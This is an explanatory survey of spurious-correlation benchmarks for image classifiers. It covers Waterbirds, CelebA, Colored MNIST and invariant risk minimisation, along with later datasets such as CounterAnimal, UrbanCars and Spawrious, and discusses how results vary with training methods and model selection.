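The CelebA errors are distributed differently. Blond men have by far the highest error rate, but they are so rare that they account for only about a tenth of the errors. More than half of the errors are dark-haired women misclassified as blond. Both kinds of error are consistent with the classifier using gender as a cue. It misclassified blond men nearly five times as often as blond women, and dark-haired women seven times as often as dark-haired men. However, it also misclassified 11% of blond women, for whom a gender cue would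 favor the right answer, so some of the errors must have another cause.

### How much do the results vary?

Published figures for standard training on Waterbirds differ widely. Chakraborty and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% for a ResNet-50, almost 17 points above Sagawa and colleagues' converged network. The more recent *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 74.9%. Anyone comparing a new method with "standard training" therefore needs to know which baseline was used.

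On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% and Liu and colleagues report 47.2%. These figures correspond to 74 and 85 correct answers out of 180, a difference of only 11 photographs.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested their Waterbirds network on birds with the backgrounds removed, and its average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 44.2%, far below the score from always answering "landbird". Even if the network had misclassified every waterbird, it would still have had to misclassify at least two in five landbirds to score so low. The network may have processed an empty background more like open water than forest, in which case removing the scenery supplied a misleading cue instead of no cue. The drop confirms that the network depended on the background, but its size is a poor measure of how much.

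### A cue set by the experimenter and a cue found in the data

The background, which is the spurious cue in Waterbirds, can be changed without changing the birds. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used Sagawa and colleagues' scripts to build Citybirds, which has the same group sizes but places the birds in front of streets and city centres or farms and fields. A standard classifier's accuracy varied across groups at least as much on Citybirds (standard deviation 15.6 points) as on Waterbirds (12.7 points). The failure is therefore not limited to lake and forest backgrounds.

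Researchers can also vary the strength of the correlation. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, they did so for both datasets and measured the worst-group accuracy of standard training:

| Strength of the correlation | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.4% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 48.7% | 30.3% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 57.2% | 45.6% | 40.0% |

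On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell by 54 points as the correlation between bird and background rose from 70% to 100%. Most of the drop came between 95% and 100%, as the last mismatched birds were removed from the training set. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports a similar result, with worst-group accuracy dropping from 74.9% to 33.4% when the two minority groups were left out of training. A few hundred mismatched pictures, 5% of the training set, largely determine whether a classifier usually follows the bird or the background when the two conflict.

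Weakening the correlation had much less effect on CelebA. At 70%, worst-group accuracy rose only to 62%, so the link between gender and hair colour does not explain all of the failures on blond men. One possible reason is wrong labels, which the same paper mentions. Another is that "Male" is not a single visual feature that researchers can vary on its own.

Many other attributes in CelebA are correlated with gender. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the dataset, reports a correlation of −0.79 between "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick" and −0.67 between "Male" and "Heavy Makeup", where −1 means that one label is present exactly when the other is absent. Blond hair clusters with attributes that include lipstick, earrings, rosy cheeks and wavy hair. *SwordBench* (2026) finds that 99.96% of the training photographs with a moustache also have the "Male" label. A classifier that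 responded to lipstick or moustaches, without representing gender more generally, could produce much the same pattern of errors as one that used gender.

Sagawa and colleagues found that lipstick labels can provide most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that gender labels provide. They trained a network with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, but defined the groups by lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training with the same strong regularisation.

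Hairstyle is harder to separate from the task because it is part of the hair itself. In CelebA, 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others, according to the counts in *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024). More than 8% of people without blond hair are bald or wear a hat, compared with almost no blond people. The researchers also noticed while looking through the photographs that short hair was less often blond, but CelebA has no label for hair length to check this. If a classifier fails to label a man with short, straight blond hair as blond, the group accuracies cannot show whether his face or his hairstyle caused the error.

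Errors may also depend on the kind of photograph. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) grouped blond people by how a network represented their pictures. It found low accuracy for blond men, as expected, but also for blond women playing sports. Accuracy for blond women overall is 89% in Liu and colleagues' results, and their gender should help the classifier. The errors might come from tied-back hair, outdoor light or an unusual pose, none of which is used to define the four groups.

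In Waterbirds, too, several features change together. Oceans and bamboo forests differ in colour, brightness and texture, and the experiment does not show which of these a network uses. Comparing the same kind of bird on land and on water therefore measures the effect of the background as a whole. In CelebA, by contrast, comparing blond men with blond women means comparing different people in different photographs.

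### The objection to CelebA's gender labels

Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should not use CelebA as a benchmark. Its "Male" label records whether an annotator perceived the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. It has no third option and does not record how that person identifies. In their view, a test based on the link between hair colour and this label reinforces ideas about gender that could harm people who are non-binary or do not conform to gender norms.

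They question whether CelebA is an acceptable benchmark, although it was among those that met their technical criteria and they included it in their own experiments. They also note that a classifier trained on the task can output only "blond" or "not blond", so it never assigns anyone a gender. The researchers who score it do assign gender, however, because worst-group accuracy requires sorting every test photograph into one of the four groups.

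The main counterargument is that a test for unequal errors needs some record of who is affected. Sagawa and colleagues chose CelebA because classifiers can learn false associations with demographic information. Without the gender labels, an average accuracy of about 95% would hide the low accuracy on blond men. This argument is strongest for systems whose errors have consequences for people. It is weaker for hair colour, a task chosen mainly because the dataset already had the labels. A researcher who only wants to compare training methods under a known correlation can use Waterbirds instead.

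The practice has continued despite the objection. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) tests its method on blond hair with gender as the spurious cue, and lists CelebA and Waterbirds among the field's widely used benchmarks.

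## What does Colored MNIST test?

Colored MNIST resembles a simpler Waterbirds, with a digit in place of the bird and a colour in place of the habitat. But a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label less well than the colour does. A classifier that relies on colour is therefore using the best evidence in its training data, whereas one that relies on habitat in Waterbirds is not.

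### Building the dataset

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave each image a label and a colour in three steps:

1. Assign a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
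3. Pick the colour that matches the final label (green for 0, red for 1), then swap it for the other colour with probability *p*.

The value of *p* depends on the *environment*, a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. It is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore matches the label in 80% of images in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but only 10% in the test environment. Shape, meaning which half of the range the digit belongs to, matches the label in 75% of images in all three environments.

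The third step assigns colour based on the final label, so colour carries information about the label flips that shape can't provide. If the step used the preliminary label instead, colour would agree with the final label in only 67.5% of the pooled training images and would be useless to a classifier that could already read the digit.

### Which cue predicts the label better?

If the two training environments are the same size, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled images. The flips and the colour swaps are independent, which gives the following proportions:

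| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour matches | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape matches | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% | 22.5% |

A classifier that always follows colour scores 85% in training and 10% at test. One that always follows shape scores 75% on both.

A better classifier might combine the two cues. The weight of each one is its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

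$$\text{colour: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73, \qquad \text{shape: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10.$$

When the labels are equally common, the best classifier adds these weights if the cues agree and follows colour, which has the larger weight, if they disagree. It is right in about 65% of the disagreements, because colour alone is correct in 21.25% of training images and shape alone in 11.25%. Shape can change this classifier's confidence, but it never changes the predicted label.

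*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reached the same result by reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In this two-bit model, the predictor with the lowest average training loss predicts the label from colour alone and is wrong on 90% of test examples.

Giving one environment more weight would not stop a classifier from relying on colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. Group DRO would therefore still favour colour if its groups were the two environments. It would favour shape if the groups were the four combinations of label and colour, because shape predicts the label correctly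 for 75% of the images in each group, while colour is always wrong in two of the groups.

The calculation also predicts that standard training does better with cleaner labels. Creager (2023) found this in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* by varying the share of flipped labels. When fewer than 10% were flipped, shape was more predictive than colour in training, and standard training did well at test. On the pooled data, the two cues are equally reliable when 15% of the labels are flipped.

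### Why the failure differs from the one on Waterbirds

In Colored MNIST, a red 7 has a 92% chance of having label 1 in one training environment, 96% in the other and 25% at test, so the best answer for the same image changes with the environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) singles out Colored MNIST for this reason among the seven datasets it compares. In the other six, a change of environment alters the images but probably not the relation between an image and its correct label.

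In Colored MNIST, even a perfect learner with unlimited pooled data would rely on colour. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in both training and test, so a gull over a forest is always a waterbird, and a classifier that recognised every bird would gain no accuracy from the habitat. If a network still relies on the habitat, the cause must be the learner, which might for example pick up easier cues first, or the shortage of mismatched birds in training.

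In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues argue that if some available classifier can reach zero error, it has zero error in every environment. Perfectly fitting training data from many environments is then a reasonable way to look for it. Waterbirds meets that condition, at least approximately, but the flipped labels in Colored MNIST prevent any classifier that uses only shape from reaching zero error.

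Real datasets may fall in between. *Understanding Domain Generalization* points out that an image can lack the information needed to determine its label, which has much the same effect as label noise. When a bird is blurred or hair is badly lit, the spurious cue is useful evidence, as colour is in Colored MNIST. A low score on CelebA's blond men could therefore reflect both kinds of failure.

It is also debatable whether colour should be called spurious here. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid the word for features that the label causes. In Colored MNIST, the final label determines the colour, apart from the random swaps. Arjovsky and colleagues more loosely call a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Colour is spurious by that definition, but a learner can't discover this from the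 pooled images alone.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The extra information is the division into environments. Colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method designed to use this difference. It looks for features of the image for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. With $\Phi$ for the features, $w$ for the classifier that uses them and $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

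$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

If $\Phi$ contains only the colour, the best classifier gives a red image an 80% chance of label 1 in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If $\Phi$ contains only the shape, a 7 has a 75% chance of label 1 in both environments, so the same classifier is best in both. Kamath and colleagues show that only two predictors meet the condition in their two-bit model, one that uses only shape and one that gives the same output for every image. IRM selects the shape predictor because it has the lower loss.

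This objective is hard to optimise because every candidate $\Phi$ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained their networks with a simpler version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The added term is a penalty with strength $\lambda$. It is large if making all the predictions more confident, or all of them less confident, would lower the loss in some environment. A network that predicted the label from colour with 85% confidence would be penalized in both environments, because it would be too confident in one and not confident enough in the other.

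### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRM with standard training and with a network that saw only greyscale images. The table gives their averages over ten runs, along with two theoretical reference points.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
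| Best possible classifier using only shape | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

Standard training produced accuracies close to those of a rule that follows colour alone. Training accuracy was 87.4%, higher than any combination of shape and colour can achieve, so the network must also have fitted some of the noise in individual images. Test accuracy was 17.1%, a little above the 10% expected from colour alone. If the network recognised every digit correctly, it followed shape rather than colour in about one in nine of the test images where the two cues disagreed.

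IRM gained almost 50 points of accuracy at test but lost 17 in training. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because a classifier that ignores colour can average at most 75% in training. IRM was still 6 points less accurate at test than the greyscale network, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that it did not become fully invariant.

The greyscale network needed no special objective because the researchers had already removed colour, knowing that its correlation with the label would reverse at test time. The network is therefore a useful reference point but not a competing method. Bell and colleagues also conclude from it that a strong spurious correlation in a dataset can be harmless to a particular model because that model can't detect the cue.

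The 75% ceiling applies only to classifiers that use shape alone. A classifier that always predicted the opposite of the label that colour indicates would score 90% at test, but nothing in the training environments supports that rule. If a method scores well above 75%, information about the test environment has probably leaked into its development.

### How were the settings chosen?

The original comparison did use that kind of information. Researchers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or $\lambda$, before training a network. According to Kamath and colleagues, the 2019 paper used arbitrary hyperparameters for standard training. For IRM, it tried random ones and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all environments, including the test environment.

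Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the IRM paper, examined how much such choices matter. They trained networks with 20 random settings per method, repeated the whole study three times and compared three ways of picking the best network. These are the accuracies in the environment with reversed colours:

| How the network was chosen | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
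| Accuracy on each training environment when left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

IRM's advantage disappeared unless the researchers could use the test environment to select models. When they selected models using held-out training images, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5%. This happens because, as in the log-odds example, a network that follows colour scores about 85% on those held-out images and one that follows shape scores at most 75%, so this selection rule rejects the networks that IRM is meant to produce. Selecting models on a left-out training environment doesn't solve the problem, because colour still predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time there.

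IRM did produce some networks that relied mostly on shape, since the 65.2% comes from the same 20 candidates, but it provided no way to identify them without test labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings, and that researchers should clearly label any result selected on test data.

Kamath and colleagues removed the selection step by comparing each method's results across 100 random settings. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than standard training, so careful selection doesn't fully explain its advantage. But the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that ignores the image.

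### When does the objective itself fail?

Even a perfect way of choosing settings would not guarantee that IRM succeeds, because its objective can have the wrong solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a mathematical model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others, called environmental features, have a varying relation to it. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the intended classifier only when there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, its best solution relies on environmental features and has a lower training loss than the intended classifier.

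Colored MNIST doesn't fit this model exactly, but it has two training environments and only one varying feature, so by this count it is an easy case. Natural backgrounds vary in brightness, texture, layout and much else, so success with two environments and two colours is weak evidence that IRM would work on photographs.

For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the intended one on the training data and has a negligible IRM penalty. It ignores the varying features where training examples are common but uses them elsewhere, so its accuracy can fall almost to zero when their correlation with the label reverses in a sufficiently different environment. The proof does not show that ordinary training would find this predictor.

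Kamath and colleagues' counterexample is much closer to Colored MNIST. In the two training environments, shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time. The colour correlation is reversed at test, so colour matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives the squared-error loss for four predictors.

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
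|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with the strongest possible penalty | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Ignoring the image | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 depends on colour even more than standard training does. Its penalty measures only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would help. The predictor it learns is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree, but these errors cancel out in each environment, so rescaling wouldn't help. Adding environments of the same kind doesn't fix this if colour predicts the label correctly more than 72% of the time in all of them.

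In this example, confidence suffers but accuracy does not. Shape is the stronger cue, so all three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, and each would be right 90% of the time at test. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as standard training, though according to the theory it should have done worse. Its failure became clearer with a network that processed the digit and the colour separately.

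A more practical difficulty is that a predictor that ignores the image always satisfies the invariance condition. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, changing the environments' noise levels by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might, made this predictor the only solution allowed by the strictest form of the penalty. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the 2019 results, reports test accuracy above 60% after extensive tuning, but training was unstable. When the penalty was too strong, the network gave every image the same output and accuracy stayed at 50%. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that one implementation of IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69 on two versions of Colored MNIST, which is ln 2, the loss from giving each label a 50% chance for every image. A different optimisation procedure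 avoided this on at least one version, and the paper's own alternative objective had lower test losses on both.

### One name for several datasets

A reference classifier has a test loss of 0.58 on one of those two versions of Colored MNIST and 0.24 on the other, which suggests that the labels are much noisier in the first. Other papers change the task. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) keeps the 25% label noise but has the classifier predict whether the digit is even or odd, and presents the training environments one after another.

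In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label has two colours, and their ratio changes from 60:40 to 40:60 between environments. IRM did no better than standard training on this data, although a greyscale classifier worked perfectly. If the two labels shared no colours, colour identified the label equally well in both environments, so there was no change in reliability for IRM to detect.

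Scores may not be comparable even when the images are built the same way. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's software, tests on each of the three environments in turn and averages the results. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) describes DomainBed's settings as "completely different" from the original ones. Standard training's average of 52.0% on DomainBed is close to chance, but it is the mean of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. Only the 10.0% comes from the original test. In the other two cases, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. Because colour is then almost uncorrelated with the label, the network learns to use the digits' shapes instead.

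Bell and colleagues' 2024 comparison of 22 training methods scores a Colored MNIST dataset by worst-group accuracy. The best method reached 71.1%, compared with 87.0% for the best method on Waterbirds. If a quarter of the digit labels were flipped, as in the original Colored MNIST, 71.1% is only about 4 points below the 75% that a perfect reader of digits would get, while the best Waterbirds score is 13 points below the 100% that a perfect recogniser of birds would get. The 71.1% can't be used to rank that method against IRM, although IRM's scores are close: 66.9% in 2019 and an average of 70.2% on DomainBed with settings chosen on test data. The 71.1% is accuracy on the worst group, the 66.9% is accuracy in one reversed environment, and the 70.2% is an average over three environments.

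## What happens with natural photographs and with several cues at once?

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds each have one spurious cue with two values, and neither looks much like a collection of real photographs, so some errors may occur because the images look unnatural. Real scenes also contain more than one feature that correlates with the label. For example, photographs of ducks tend to show reeds and other ducks as well as water. Later datasets address one limitation or the other, but those built from real photographs lose some of the control that makes Waterbirds easy to interpret.

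### Real photographs sorted by background

CounterAnimal contains unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each on two types of background. Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) because most earlier test sets were designed for classifiers trained on ImageNet, and might not reveal spurious cues that CLIP had learned from captioned images on the web. CLIP can classify images *zero-shot*, without training on the task's examples. It compares an image with the words "A photo of" followed by each candidate name, and picks the closest match.

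The researchers selected the photographs in four steps:

1. Collect the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. Remove poor photographs by hand, including those with the wrong animal, several kinds of animal, or an animal that is mostly hidden or too small in the picture.
3. Give each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as snow, grass, water or sky, and drop those that are hard to label.
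4. Run one CLIP model on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates. Keep an animal if the model's accuracy differs by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy becomes the "easy" group and the one with the lowest becomes the "hard" group.

This left 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model in the last step was a ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP networks, trained on the web collection LAION-400M. These are its results for five of the animals:

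| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Averaged over all 45 animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, is a fairer example because it was not used in the selection. Its accuracy fell 15.1 points, from 85.4% to 70.3%.

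The 30-point drop is biased upwards because Wang and colleagues measured it with the same model and photographs they had used to choose the backgrounds. If the model does badly on some background by chance, that background becomes the hard group. An average animal has about 159 easy photographs and 132 hard ones. With groups of that size and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so some animals could pass the 5-point threshold by chance. Chance can't explain an average drop of 30 points, but it may have inflated the figure. Two other CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 architecture, trained on different data, dropped by about 24 points.

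The model used to select the backgrounds also affects which classifiers look robust. On CounterAnimal, classifiers trained on ImageNet generally lose less accuracy than CLIP models. When Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, CLIP models were more robust. CounterAnimal's results therefore apply to backgrounds that were difficult for one CLIP model, and don't establish which type of classifier relies more on backgrounds in general.

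The easy and hard backgrounds were selected by accuracy, not frequency, and some of the hard ones are quite ordinary. For sea lions, the easy background is sand and the hard one is water; for jaguars, they are water and a tree. Researchers still often describe the two groups as common and unusual backgrounds. *SwordBench*, which takes its training images from the easy group, calls them "common" and "uncommon".

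The animals may also look different on the two backgrounds. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, and an arctic fox on grass may have its brown summer coat instead of its white winter one. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) both dispute that the drop measures only reliance on backgrounds.

### Real photographs organised by context

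Two other collections group photographs by what they show, without using a model's errors. *MetaShift* (2022) divides photographs of 410 classes into 12,868 sets. The photographs come from Visual Genome, which has detailed annotations of the objects in each picture. Each set has an explanation of what distinguishes it, and a score measures how different any two sets are. A researcher can therefore train a classifier on photographs of an animal in one context and test it on the same kind of animal in a slightly or very different context.

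*NICO++* (2022) uses the same contexts for every category, so the context can vary while the categories stay fixed. The contexts form three clusters: location (such as indoors or outdoors), background (such as on grass or near water) and time (such as in dim light or in winter). Networks generally did better when the test covered a single cluster than when it covered more than one. The researchers conclude that generalising to a diverse range of new contexts is harder.

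Researchers can also control the strength of a correlation without editing any pictures. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) did this with 13 pairs of objects from COCO. In each pair, the classifier had to detect the main object, and the other object served as the spurious cue. Each training set had 2,000 photographs, with each object in half of them, and the researchers varied how often the two appeared together. In the most strongly correlated sets, 97.5% of the photographs with the spurious object also contained the main one. That works out to 975 photographs with both objects, 975 with neither, and 25 with each object alone.

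This gives real photographs a correlation of known strength, much like the 95% in Waterbirds. But it does not isolate the effect of the second object, because photographs that contain it may also differ in setting, lighting or the number of people. The researchers also warn that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that the classifier relies on the intended spurious cue.

### Two spurious cues in one image

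UrbanCars again uses pasted images but adds a second spurious cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) placed a car in the middle of each image, with a street or country scene behind it and another object to its right. The classifier has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep. There are eight groups, one for each combination of car type, background and object type.

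In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the training set has 4,000 images of each kind of car, so only about 20 of the 8,000 images have two mismatched cues. Having as many urban cars as country cars also avoids a complication of Waterbirds, where landbirds far outnumber waterbirds.

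Worst-group accuracy would usually reflect only the groups with two mismatched cues. Li and colleagues therefore measured how far accuracy fell below the average for each type of mismatch. They weighted that average by each group's share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.6%. It lost 15.3 points when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were, which left its accuracy at about 28%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

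The loss from two mismatched cues is much larger than the other two losses combined, but it could arise without any special interaction between the cues. As in Colored MNIST, evidence from independent cues adds up. A background that matches the car 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1, and the object gives the same odds. If they point to different labels, they cancel out, leaving only the evidence from the car. If both point to the wrong label, they give odds of 19 × 19, or 361, to 1 against the right one. A network that combined the evidence this way would do fairly well with one misleading cue but badly with two.

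### Suppressing one cue

Li and colleagues then trained networks with methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious cues, including group DRO. For group DRO, they defined the groups by the label and either both cues or only one. The table gives the average accuracy and the points lost for each mismatch, averaged over six runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
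|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, the accuracy drop from a mismatched background fell from 15.3 to 4.2 points, but the drop from a mismatched object more than doubled. With labels only for the object, the drop from a mismatched background doubled. Li and colleagues compare this pattern to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

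The design of the dataset suggests why this happens. When only the background has labels, urban cars on country backgrounds form a minority group, but the object beside them is still an urban one 95% of the time. A network can therefore lower its loss on this group by relying more on the object, without learning anything new about cars. Group DRO does not penalise this, because its groups do not separate images with matching objects from images with mismatched ones.

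Suppressing one cue with group DRO made the networks rely more on the unlabelled cue, but it also made them more accurate when both cues were mismatched. Accuracy in that case was about 40% for each of the one-cue versions of group DRO, compared with 28% for standard training.

Methods that don't use cue labels can have the same problem. Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, trains one network briefly, then trains a second that sees the first network's mistakes more often. On UrbanCars, the outcome depended on when the first network's training stopped. After one pass through the training images, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images, so its mistakes were mostly images with a mismatched background. The second network then lost 8.1 points from a mismatched background and 13.3 from a mismatched object. After two passes, the first network relied more on the object,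 and the second network lost 23.3 points from the background and 5.3 from the object.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces both dependencies together. It lost 2.1 points from the background, 2.7 from the object and 5.9 from both. The method trains on extra images in which either the background or the object has been swapped for one that goes with the other kind of car, so researchers must know both cues in advance and be able to cut them out of the picture.

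The evidence is weaker for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that classifiers use it. Adding a similar watermark to every ImageNet validation image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. To test whether suppressing the background makes this dependence worse, they trained on images with altered backgrounds. The background gap fell from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while the gain in carton accuracy from adding the watermark rose from 30 to 36 points.

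However, ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so those 6 points amount to three photographs. Across all classes, the loss from the watermark shrank slightly, from 25.4 to 25.0 points. This evidence is much less convincing than the UrbanCars result, where reliance on the other cue doubled.

A second cue can also reduce reliance on the first. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on images where backgrounds, watermarks or both were correlated with the label. Backgrounds harmed accuracy more than watermarks when each was the only spurious cue, and networks trained with both usually scored in between. The paper also notes that UrbanCars fixes the position and size of its cues. The car's box is always half the width of the image and the other object's box a quarter of the width of the image, so a network can learn where each cue will be instead of having to find it, as it would in a real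 street.

### Generated images

An image generator can blend an object into its background better than cutting and pasting can, while still letting researchers choose the object and the background. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) consists of dog pictures made this way, with breed as the label and background as the spurious cue. It has two types of correlation, each at three levels of difficulty.

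In the one-to-one version, each breed goes with its own background in training, as in Waterbirds. In the many-to-many version, a group of breeds goes with a group of backgrounds. For example, two breeds might both appear in deserts and jungles, while two others appear on beaches and in snow. A desert would narrow the choice to two breeds, but the network would still have to use the dog's appearance to choose between them. It could therefore learn a good deal about dogs and still misclassify one against a background its breed didn't have in training. Lynch and colleagues tested group robustness methods using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and none exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest split.

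*ImageNet-D* (2024) describes the pasted pictures in ImageNet-9 as unrealistic. Partly for that reason, it uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make test images for existing classifiers. Its background subset shows objects in settings from unrelated classes. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, the dataset covers 113 classes based on ImageNet. The dataset is meant to find realistic images on which vision models fail, so a low score on it would not show how often an unrelated background causes errors.

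Image generators are trained on real pictures, where objects and settings are correlated, so they may draw a dog less accurately in a setting where that breed rarely appears. If a classifier misidentifies the dog, the cause could be the background or a badly drawn dog. Pasting a photographed bird onto a new background avoids this problem.

### Changing size and position as well

Most datasets made by pasting objects onto new backgrounds either fix the object's size and position or leave them as they were in the original photograph. In ImageNet, the object is usually near the centre, and its bounding box takes up about half of the image on average. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) introduces Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a dataset that tests how classifiers perform when an object is smaller, off-centre or in front of another background.

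The researchers cut out the rectangle around each object and used an inpainting network to fill the hole. They resized the rectangle to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, over either its own filled-in background or one from another class. These combinations make 12 groups. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the networks they tested, which scored 85.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

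| Share of the image covered by the object's box | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

For a centred object, a random background lowered accuracy by 12 points at the largest object size and by 39 points at the smallest. The object's position mattered less than its size. A single figure for how much a classifier relies on backgrounds therefore depends heavily on the size of the test objects.

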